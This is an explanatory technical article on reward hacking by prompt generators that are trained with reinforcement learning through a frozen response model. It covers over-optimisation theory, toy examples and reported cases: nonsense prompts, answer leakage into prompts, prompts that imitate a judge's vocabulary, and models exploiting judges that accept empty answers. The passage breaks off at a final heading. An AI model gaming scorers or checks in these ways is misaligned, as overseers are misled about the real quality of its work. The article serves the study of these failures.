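# Reward hacking by prompt generators trained through a response model: how it happens, what has been observed, and what limits it

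## What is a prompt generator, and how does it earn its reward through another model?

A prompt generator is a language model that writes prompts for a second model, the *response model*, which may produce text or images. Its designers train it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical score for each and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The response model answers the generator's prompt, and a *scorer* gives the generator a score based mostly on that answer rather than on the prompt. The response model is usually frozen, meaning that training does not change its weights.

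Prompt generators are useful because language models are sensitive to wording, so a better prompt can raise accuracy a good deal. Many of the strongest models are also available only through a commercial interface that lets customers change the prompt but not the weights. However, a prompt generator can also engage in *reward hacking*, which means raising the score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. It has more room for this than a model that answers questions itself, because its prompts can exploit quirks of both the response model and the scorer.

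### The training loop

A convenient running example comes from Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025), in *PRL* (short for "Prompts from Reinforcement Learning"). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, to write instructions for a frozen copy of the same model. In one of their tasks the response model has to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One round of training goes roughly like this:

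1. The training program draws an input $x$, here a review sentence.
2. The generator, with weights $\theta$, writes a prompt $p$. It samples from $\pi_\theta(p \mid x)$, the probabilities it assigns to possible prompts. (PRL's generator works from a short task description and never sees the individual sentence, in which case $\pi_\theta$ simply ignores $x$.)
3. The response model $M$ receives $p$ together with $x$ and produces a response $y$.
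4. The scorer computes $R(x, y)$.
5. The training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ so that high-scoring prompts become more probable. $M$ and the scorer stay as they were.

The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, p)} \left[ R(x, y) \right]$$

This is an average over inputs, the prompts the generator might write, and the responses the response model might give. The prompt does not appear in $R$, so it affects the average only through the responses it makes likely. The probabilities of those responses, averaged over prompts, form the *induced response distribution*, $q_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_p \pi_\theta(p \mid x)\, M(y \mid x, p)$. Two prompts that lead to the same responses receive the same average reward, even if they look very different to a human reader.

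Real systems add some reward terms that depend directly on the generator's own text. Batorski and colleagues split the reward into $R = R_{\text{gen}} + R_{\text{eval}}$. $R_{\text{gen}}$ rewards format. The generator must put its reasoning between one pair of tags and the finished prompt between another, and it earns up to 0.75 for using each of the four tags exactly once and another 0.75 for the right overall structure. $R_{\text{eval}}$ scores the response. In classification tasks, it gives 1 point if the response is a valid label and 1 more if the label is correct.

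Only 1 of the 3.5 available points depends on the answer being correct. A prompt that made the response model answer "positive" to every review would average 3.0 on a balanced dataset. This is less of a problem because the training algorithm compares prompts with one another, so points that every prompt earns cancel out.

PRL scores each prompt on a random sample of training examples and averages the results. Across seven classification datasets, the final prompts reached a mean accuracy of 82.14%, compared with 75.59% for one set of human-written instructions. Partway through training, the generator also began to insert invented examples into its prompts ("The acting was superb…", labelled positive), although the reward had no term for including examples. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, deleting these examples cut accuracy from 77.95% to 66.75%. This case is harmless,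 but it illustrates that the objective rewards anything in the prompt that raises the score.

### Why no gradient passes through the response model

Ordinary neural-network training works backwards from the loss through every operation that produced it to compute how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. This doesn't work for a prompt generator trained through a response model, because the prompt consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. The response model may also be accessible only through an interface that returns text. Prompt generators are therefore trained with the *policy gradient*. *GDB-Reward* (Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to get around the same obstacle with a frozen image generator that renders graphic designs.

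The derivation is short. Write $\bar r(x,p)$ for the average score that prompt $p$ gets on input $x$, once the response model has answered and the scorer has marked the answer. For a single input the objective is then $\sum_p \pi_\theta(p \mid x)\, \bar r(x,p)$. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, and $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \bar r(x,p)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(p \mid x) \right]$$

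The derivative involves only the generator's own log-probabilities. The response model and the scorer contribute a single number, which the training program can estimate by running them. The program samples some prompts, gets their scores, and makes the tokens of high-scoring prompts more probable and those of low-scoring prompts less probable. The method therefore works even when the response model's weights are private, but the update carries no information about why a prompt scored well.

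### One training step, with numbers

PRL and GDB-Reward both use a version of the policy gradient called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. The generator writes a group of prompts for the same task, and each prompt's score counts only relative to the rest of the group. The result is the prompt's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}$$

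Suppose the group has four prompts, the number PRL uses, and they score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.173, so the first three prompts each get an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth gets +1.73. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token in the fourth prompt, useful or not, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. (Full GRPO also limits the size of each step.) The advantages depend on how one computes the standard deviation of a small group, as *OR Else* (2026) briefly notes. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ gives −0.5 and +1.5.

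If the last score were 0.51 instead of 0.9, the advantages would be the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. A trick that raises the score by 0.01 is therefore reinforced about as strongly as a real improvement that raises it by 0.4, provided the other scores in the group are identical. In practice they rarely are, and noise would often hide so small a difference. Still, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups with little variation, and it discusses a proposal to drop the division.

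The fourth prompt may have scored 0.9 because it explained the task better, because it contained a phrase that leads the response model to write something the scorer overrates, or by luck. If each score is an accuracy over ten questions, and the response model has an even chance of getting each one right, a given prompt will score 0.9 or higher about 1% of the time. About one in 24 groups of four prompts will therefore contain such a prompt by chance.

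The effect of luck tends to average out, because a prompt that scored high by luck will score lower next time. But a prompt that exploits a flaw in the scorer keeps scoring high, and training reinforces it exactly as it would reinforce a good instruction, since $R_i$ is the formula's only input.

### One prompt or many, frozen or moving

*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt rewriting that depends on the individual input from rewriting that ignores it. PRewrite and PRL both ignore the input and produce one prompt per task. The designers can then read that prompt, keep it and discard the generator.

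*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Advisor Models, a system in which the generator writes new advice for every input and so has to keep running alongside the response model. In one version, the response model makes a first attempt, the generator comments on it, and the response model revises. On a set of tax problems, GPT-4.1 mini alone was right 64.8% of the time. Advice from an untrained generator lowered this to 52.0%, and advice from the trained one raised it to 76.8%. Advice for each input is more flexible than a fixed prompt, but it is harder to audit because there is no single text to read, and because the generator sees the question and can include its own attempt at an answer in the advice.

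In all these systems the response model is frozen, so a given prompt's expected score stays the same throughout training. Other designs train both models. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a prompt writer and an image generator together on shared rewards, but each gets its own policy-gradient update and no gradient flows between them. *Complementary RL* (2026) trains two text models in a similar way. One writes notes from past experience and the other acts on them, and each note earns +1 if the episode it guided succeeded and −1 if it failed. When both models learn, a prompt's expected score can change as the response model changes, which makes a rising score harder to interpret.

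### What does the scoring

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), groups scorers by the source of their scores. A *reward model* is a network trained on human preferences or ratings to predict how good a response is. A *judge* is a language model instructed to grade responses. A *verifier* is a program that checks a response, for example against a known answer or unit tests.

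Asawa and colleagues score outputs in several ways. A verifier marks the tax answers 0 or 1. GPT-5 mini judges whether a media review suits a given reading level. For translations from Kalamang, a language with very few written resources, a formula measures character overlap with a reference translation. Deganutti and colleagues average several measures into one reward, including ImageReward, a reward model for pictures, and a text-recognition program that checks the lettering in a design.

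Verifiers are in many ways the safest choice, but someone still has to decide what counts as a correct response. Batorski and colleagues ran PRL on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, under two scoring rules. With the same problems and response model, accuracy was 86.15% when the response could show its working before the final answer and 29.30% when only a bare integer counted. Much of a prompt's success therefore depends on satisfying the scorer's rules.

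### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and drift

Whatever its type, the scorer supplies a *proxy score*, which stands in for the *true quality* that the designers care about. In the same survey, Wang and colleagues call the difference between the two the proxy gap. Their definition of reward hacking is a little stricter than the one above, because it requires training to make outputs with a high proxy score more likely while true quality gets worse. The looser definition seems more useful for a prompt generator, since a prompt that raises the score without changing the answers already defeats the purpose.

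*Over-optimisation* is the pattern in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Reward hacking is one explanation for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the pattern in models that answer directly, with no prompt generator. They trained against small reward models and used a larger one to stand in for human judgement. The larger model's score rose at first, then fell as training continued.

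To measure how far training had moved the model, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a prompt generator it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(p \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference generator*, normally the model as it stood before training. The divergence is zero if the two assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the trained generator comes to favour prompts that the reference would seldom write. A *KL penalty* subtracts some multiple of it from the reward. Note that the formula compares prompts. The responses those prompts lead to do not appear in it.

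### From RLPrompt to RLPE

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) built an early version of the whole set-up in *RLPROMPT*. They trained a small network inside a frozen language model to write prompts of two or five tokens, many of them unreadable, for the language model RoBERTa-large. They used soft Q-learning, a relative of the policy gradient, and normalised the scores in the same way that GRPO later made standard. They also warn that if the reward is the probability of the correct label, the generator may find a prompt that pushes the response model towards one class regardless of the input.

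Two years later Kong and colleagues trained a full language model, PaLM 2-S, as the generator, and its prompts raised accuracy on GSM8K from 29.9% to 52.0%. PRL and Advisor Models followed in 2025.

The main alternative to training is *prompt search*, which improves a prompt by proposing and testing revisions without changing any model's weights. Two well-known tools, GEPA and TextGrad, have a language model read the failures and suggest a rewrite. PRL combines training with search by testing ten candidate prompts every hundred steps and keeping the best one so far. Without this step, its mean accuracy on the classification tasks falls from 82.14% to 79.50%. Search also optimises against a scorer, so it can run into the same scorer flaws without any reinforcement learning.

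*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, October 2026) strengthened the case for training the generator. Its generator, a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, reads ten records of the response model's work, each showing the question, the reasoning, the reply, the verdict and the correct answer. The generator then writes one reusable prompt for the response model, a frozen gpt-oss-20b. The generator's reward is the response model's accuracy on those same ten questions when given the prompt, as judged by a verifier. Training one generator took 12,800 prompts.

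On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, the resulting prompts scored 0.516 on separate test questions. Prompts written by gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5, two frontier models from mid-2026, scored 0.448 and 0.414. The small generator's prompts also scored higher on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems (0.275 against 0.230 and 0.222).

On the planning benchmark PlanBench, it scored 0.466, well behind claude-opus-5 at 0.581. On JustLogic, a logic benchmark absent from training, the trained generators scored between 0.530 and 0.544, while gpt-5.6-sol scored 0.596 and GEPA 0.655. Even so, this small model wrote better prompts than much larger ones on two of three benchmarks, which is a good reason to train prompt generators.

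The generator sees the ten correct answers, and its reward depends on those same ten questions, so a prompt that merely listed the answers could score very well in training and be worthless afterwards. A high training score alone could not have ruled this out, but the gains on separate test questions indicate that Singhal and colleagues got something more useful than a list of answers.

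## Why can the score rise while the answers get no better?

Testing a prompt on separate questions, as Singhal and colleagues did, shows whether it has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it exploits a flawed scorer, because the same scorer marks the test answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls such memorising overfitting and distinguishes it from over-optimisation, in which the model gets better at earning the score on new inputs as well as old ones.

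### The proxy gap and the three sources of a gain

Let $J(\theta)$ be the generator's expected score, as before, and let $Q(\theta)$ be the expected true quality of the same responses. The proxy gap is then

$$g(\theta) = J(\theta) - Q(\theta)$$

The gap is meaningful only if both quantities are on the same scale, such as 0 to 1. The definition follows *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a theoretical comparison of reward hacking through weights, through selection among responses and through prompts. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap has changed since the start of training. The harm begins when training widens the gap. A scorer that rates every response 0.2 too high has a gap of 0.2 but does no harm, because it still ranks the responses correctly.

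Any gain in score is therefore a gain in quality plus a widening of the gap. With a prompt generator, the gain in quality can be split again, since some of it may depend on the particular response model. Write $M$ for the response model used in training and $M'$ for another model that receives the same prompts. Then

$$\Delta J = \underbrace{\Delta Q_{M'}}_{\text{better answers in general}} + \underbrace{(\Delta Q_M - \Delta Q_{M'})}_{\text{peculiar to } M} + \underbrace{\Delta g}_{\text{scorer errors}}$$

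Suppose the score rises by 0.10, while true quality rises by 0.06 with $M$ and by 0.02 with $M'$. Then 0.02 of the gain is general, 0.04 is specific to $M$, and the remaining 0.04 comes from the scorer's errors.

Whether the middle term is a problem depends on which response model the designers plan to use. If they will only use $M$, a prompt that corrects one of its quirks is a real improvement. But Asawa and colleagues propose training a generator with a cheap response model and then using it with a frontier model, where only the first term is useful.

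In prompt search, prompts tuned for one model can either help or harm others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took prompts tuned for one model on chess puzzles and gave them unchanged to other models. Of 49 such transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one of eleven models lowered the accuracy of the others by 1.4% on average on a benchmark of logical inference between sentences. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama and GPT-4.1 too, but generally by less, and sometimes they did harm.

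A successful transfer doesn't rule out scorer errors. If a judge overrates confident language, a prompt that asks for confident language will raise the score of any response model that follows instructions. Detecting this requires scoring the same responses with a different judge. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), another prompt-search system, rescored stored responses with judges from other model families. Its prompts kept their lead over a rival method's under every judge, which makes it less likely that the original judge's bias explains the lead. This isn't conclusive either, because judges can share a bias.

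### What is special about acting through a prompt

A model that writes its own answers can, given enough training, learn to produce almost any response. A prompt generator can only produce responses that the frozen response model can be prompted to give. In the notation of the last section, the induced response distribution is an average over prompts, so

$$q_\theta(y \mid x) \le \max_p M(y \mid x, p)$$

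Training the generator cannot make a response more likely than it is under the single prompt that most favours it. The expected score is also an average over prompts, so the generator maximises it for a given input by writing the highest-scoring prompt every time.

This limit may be looser than it sounds. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) studied which next tokens a prompt can make a language model produce. Prompts of at most ten tokens could make the model produce the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage over 97% of the time, and the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens were reachable too. The study tested single tokens rather than whole answers, and reinforcement learning may not find a suitable prompt even if one exists. Still, a prompt generator may be able to elicit strange responses that the response model rarely gives unprompted.

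If the generator writes one prompt per task, a single added sentence can change the response to every input. Wahi points out that this can help a generator find a useful rule or, equally, a systematic shortcut in the scoring. The length of a change is a poor guide to its effect, since a long addition may do very little.

### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of over-optimisation. They replaced human judges with a six-billion-parameter model, which they called the *gold* model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels.

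They optimised against these proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which a model writes $n$ responses and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. Let $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ be the distance from the starting model. The gain in gold score fitted these formulas:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

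The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how steeply quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly it is pulled back down. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-n peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

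Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later. The size of the model being trained mattered much less. Quality peaked at nearly the same distance for a policy with six billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the proxy gap was about the same.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of scorer error. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. This noise makes the score rise faster than quality, but it can't make quality fall. Quality can fall only if the errors get worse as the responses become more unusual. For example, a reward model might have learned from ordinary responses that longer ones are better,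 and go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

Later studies have found the same rise and fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the design with a gold model based on Llama3-8B, and most of the standard training methods tested over-optimised. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

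Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues did not have. In their theory, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is here the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. While $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, this gives the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gains closely matched the predicted dependence on data ($R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels contained no noise). However, the experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses and did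 not train a policy.

When the scorer is a language model acting as judge, studies disagree on whether it helps for the judge to reason before giving a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories and rated them with a separate gold judge. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, the models trained with judges that answered straight away got higher gold ratings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the story-writing model's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. In contrast, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that did not reason led to severe reward hacking, while models trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to a gold judge.

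Both results may well be right, since the tasks and the training of the judges differ. Neither shows which sort of judge is safer, partly because a gold judge is itself a model that a policy might learn to fool. But a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set seems to be a poor predictor of what happens when a model trains against that judge.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) offers a partial explanation. In its theoretical analysis, errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most of the harm. A proxy that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly and misgrades the rest still gives nearly optimal results at moderate KL. A test set of ordinary responses contains few high-scoring ones, so it can miss the most harmful errors.

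All these curves come from models that write the responses themselves. There appears to be no published curve of proxy score against true quality for a trained prompt generator. The nearest evidence is a few isolated comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), also by Wahi, reports a case of prompt search in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's vocabulary, without improving the precision of the defects found. *POET* (2025) shows examples of an image-prompt rewriter that aims for beauty and sometimes leads to pictures that no longer match the request.

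A prompt generator's curve may not look like Gao and colleagues'. Their horizontal axis measures change in the responses, whereas the usual KL divergence for a prompt generator measures change in the prompts. The curve can vary even among methods that only select responses. Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the scorer's errors.

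### A system with five possible outputs

Wahi's paper includes a toy model that is small enough to calculate exactly. The system has only five possible outputs, and two faulty scorers rate them:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −1 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
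| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |

Output c is the best, and average true quality starts at 0.31. Scorer A badly overrates d and e, which are rare. Scorer B badly overrates a, which is worthless and makes up half of the system's outputs.

Flexible optimisation, the stand-in for training a model's weights, multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is that output's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 20, high-scoring outputs come to hold most of the probability. The prompt-like method has a single parameter $t$, which ranges from −2 to 2, and multiplies each probability by $e^{tf}$. Raising $t$ makes c, d and e all more common and a less common. This formula captures how one instruction changes the probabilities of many outputs at once, though, as Wahi says, real prompts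 don't follow it.

Under scorer A, flexible optimisation first lifts true quality to about 0.67 by favouring c. It then shifts towards d and e, and quality drops to 0.40. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68 and eventually falls to 0.10, because with enough samples it returns e almost every time. The prompt-like method can't concentrate on the overrated outputs without also producing c, so it finishes with a true quality of 0.60 and a score of 0.79.

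Even here, the protection depends on the limit on $t$. Setting $t = 3$ in the same formula raises the score to 0.88 and lowers true quality to 0.52.

Under scorer B, true quality falls from the start with both flexible optimisation and best-of-n. The prompt-like method turns its dial the other way, to −2, and the worthless output a rises to 92% of the total. True quality drops to 0.04 while the score rises from 0.75 to 0.87, which would look like modest, steady progress to anyone tracking only the score.

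On these numbers the prompt-like method does worse than flexible optimisation, which still has a true quality of about 0.09 at $\lambda = 20$. Scorer B rates c almost as highly as a, so flexible optimisation keeps some of c. The dial can't do that, because any move towards a is also a move away from c. The endpoints are arbitrary, so the ranking of the two methods means little, but the example shows that a crude control can remove good outputs that score well.

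### When limited reach protects

The prompt generator's limited influence over the response model therefore helps only if the scorer's errors are on responses very different from those the system usually produces. If the scorer overrates something the response model already does often, making it slightly more common is enough to raise the score without improving the answers.

Wahi makes the same point about distance with an even smaller example. Three outputs are equally likely and all have a true quality of 0, but the scorer gives the second one a 1. The proxy gap therefore equals the probability of the second output, which starts at 1/3. Changing the probabilities to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) gives a KL divergence of 0.280 from the start and shrinks the gap to 0.15. Changing them to (0.33, 0.40, 0.27) gives a divergence of only 0.013 but widens the gap to 0.40. The direction of the change matters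 more than its size here. A KL bound can limit how much the gap may widen at a given distance, but it doesn't show which of two systems has the wider gap.

An experiment with a model that writes its own responses supports this. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as its only source of reward. They considered 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept, for example a lone "{". Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each kind by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the kind with the highest product was the first to increase sharply. The kind that the judge accepted most often was first in only six of those 12.

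These empty answers were initially so rare (19 in 174,760 responses) that Lyu and colleagues had to add them to the model's earlier training data. In runs without this addition, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that two of the biases planted in a judge went unexploited, probably because the behaviour they rewarded was rare.

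The rarity of a behaviour in the response model is less reassuring when a prompt generator is being trained, because the generator's prompts could make that behaviour common. The relevant quantity is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the prompts the generator is likely to write, $\sum_p \pi_\theta(p \mid x)\, M(\text{behaviour} \mid x, p)$. For example, a response model may seldom praise its own answers when left alone, but an ordinary instruction such as "explain why your answer is correct" could make self-praise common in a single step.

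## How can a prompt generator exploit the response model?

A response model reacts to many features of a prompt besides its meaning, and a generator can learn to use any of them that raises the score. It may find strings that raise the score but mean nothing to a human reader. It may solve the problem itself, so that the response model only has to copy the answer. It may also fit its prompts so closely to one response model that they work poorly with others. Even a perfectly accurate verifier would not prevent these exploits.

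### Prompts that make no sense to people

RLPrompt, an early system by Deng and colleagues, produced the best-known nonsense prompts. Its reward depended only on what the response model did, so it didn't encourage the generator to write readable text. In the classification tasks, RLPrompt put the prompt between an input sentence and a blank, and RoBERTa-large filled the blank with a label word such as "great" or "terrible".

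Training used only 16 examples per class. The five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy on seven datasets of reviews and news, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts and 72.2% for prompts containing solved examples. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the learned prompts scored 92.5% and the hand-written one 82.8%. One learned prompt, "imentariesariesaryary", reached about 80% accuracy at sorting news by topic.

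Deng and colleagues also trained prompts that make GPT-2-xl turn negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa. One prompt included "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". To test whether readable prompts would work as well, they limited the generator at each step to the 20 most likely next tokens according to GPT-2. This produced prompts such as "I love my life (". The main score, which combines preserved content, correct style and fluency, fell from 61.4 to about 47.

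Plain English can work nearly as well as nonsense. One of the three hand-written prompts, which asked for a more positive or more negative rewrite, scored 62.3, while the best learned prompt scored 62.8. Five tokens leave very little room for an instruction, so a search among strings that short may have to rely on odd associations.

Strange prompts can still work on other models. Deng and colleagues trained two-token prompts for SST-2 on seven models and tested each set on all seven. Prompts trained on GPT-2-medium scored 90.5% on RoBERTa-large, almost the same as prompts trained on RoBERTa-large itself (90.7%), even though GPT-2 continues text and RoBERTa fills in blanks. Prompts trained on small models often worked at least as well on large ones.

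Prompts often failed when moved from a larger model to a smaller one. Those trained on GPT-2-large scored 88.1% on that model but 65.5% on the smallest GPT-2. Prompts trained on the smallest RoBERTa scored between 59% and 66% on the GPT-2 models, where guessing would give about 50%. So many models share some of these quirks, perhaps because they learned from similar text, but not others.

A small change to a prompt can help on one model and hurt on another. Deng and colleagues noticed that words like "Absolutely" kept appearing in the learned prompts, and they combined some of them by hand. "Absolutely" alone scored 91.7% on RoBERTa-large and 87.8% on GPT-2-large. Lengthening it to "Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute" raised the RoBERTa-large score by one point, to 92.7%, but lowered the GPT-2-large score by 14 points, to 73.8%.

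### Is it reward hacking if the answers are right?

There is a good argument that this isn't reward hacking, because the scores rose through better outputs rather than a flaw in the scoring. The classification results come from test sentences with known labels, so the response model did classify more of them correctly. For the rewriting task, five people rated 100 outputs from each system on a scale of 1 to 5. Outputs from the learned prompts scored 4.41 for preserving content and 4.68 for style, compared with 4.25 and 4.38 for a hand-written prompt, though they scored slightly lower for fluency, at 4.80 against 4.86.

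The opposing argument is that designers want more than accuracy on one test set. An engineer can read an ordinary instruction and reasonably guess how it will work on unusual inputs, but can't do that with a nonsense string like "imentariesariesaryary". Such a string may also get its accuracy in a way the designers would reject if they could see it. For example, if 90% of the training reviews are positive, a string that makes the response model answer "great" to every review scores 90%, and the designers can't tell from its text that it works this way.

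Deng and colleagues took two precautions against this. They trained on equal numbers of examples from each class, and they based the reward on the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong one. They multiplied this gap by 200 if the response model was right and by 180 if it was wrong. With two balanced classes, a prompt that always makes the model answer "great" with 99% probability earns an average reward of 9.8. A prompt that makes the model answer correctly 80% of the time, with the same confidence, earns 121.5.

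It seems better not to call a nonsense prompt reward hacking if the verifier is right and the test data resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. The main drawback of nonsense prompts is that they make oversight harder, because a reader can't spot an exploit in them as easily as in a readable prompt that said "always answer positive."

A correct verifier can also leave it unclear what the designers wanted. Singhal and colleagues found this with PlanBench, where the response model has to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Their training version accepts any valid plan, however long. When they asked gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 to write prompts for it, many of the prompts told the response model to put every block on the table and then build the goal, which always works but wastes many moves. One prompt included the phrase "extra moves cost nothing".

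Singhal and colleagues did not train either of these models. The small generator they did train never found the trick, and many of its prompts asked for short plans. They noticed the ambiguity only after training, so they ran the final evaluation on a version of the task that accepts only the shortest plans. Scores fell by 23.0 points for gpt-5.6-sol, 20.3 for claude-opus-5 and 15.9 for the trained generator. Whether the trick was an exploit or a sensible method depends on whether plan length matters. Either way, a capable model may find such an ambiguity by reading the task description, without any reinforcement learning.

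Singhal and colleagues trained their generator with no KL penalty, yet it also wrote ordinary English, probably because it started as a fluent language model and trained for only 50 steps. One of its prompts forbids the response model from using words like "probably" and "maybe" and tells it to trace every step. A prompt like this can also depend on a quirk of the response model. That model ran at low reasoning effort, and they chose benchmarks on which more effort raised its accuracy, usually by at least 10 to 15 points. The prompt may therefore work mainly by stopping this particular model from giving up early.

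### Doing the task inside the prompt

A generator can also raise the score by putting the answer in the prompt, which is known as *answer leakage*. This is possible in RLPE, Singhal and colleagues' system, because its reward comes from the same ten questions whose answers the generator has just read. A prompt could include "if the puzzle has the numbers 2, 2, 13 and 7, answer (13 + 7) + (2 + 2)" and similar lines for the other nine. It would get a reward close to 1, but on new puzzles from Enigmata it would probably score about 0.35, the same as the response model with the plain baseline prompt. The generator's instructions state that the same prompt will be used for every question and must not specialise in one type of puzzle, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

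The gains on separate test puzzles can't have come from such a list. Singhal and colleagues also don't report any prompt that lists answers, and the trained prompt they print in full contains only general rules.

The generator may never have tried this trick, because a model that follows its instructions will rarely write a list of answers. Scoring each prompt on ten other training questions would still be safer, and would take the same number of calls to the response model.

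The line between helping and answering is harder to draw when the generator writes new advice for every input. Advisor Models, built by Asawa and colleagues, includes a task in which each user secretly prefers reviews of a certain length. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + |\text{length} - \text{preferred length}| \,/\, \text{preferred length}}$$

One user, Matei, wants ten-word responses. Before training, the generator recommended 500 to 600 words for a review of *Frankenstein*, and a 550-word review would earn a reward of about 0.02. After training, it recommended 8 to 10 words and added a complete example: "Frankenstein is a well-crafted horror book that is easy to read." The response model could earn 0.91 by copying this 11-word sentence.

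The system was meant to draw on the larger model's writing ability, but with this copying, the small generator would have written the review. Matei would still get a review of about the right length, so the copying does no obvious harm. The reward measures only length, so it doesn't depend on which model wrote the review.

This kind of copying is much less useful on hard problems if the generator can't work out the answer itself. Asawa and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter generator to advise GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and found no significant improvement after 20 passes through the training data.

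### A teacher that learned to repeat the solution

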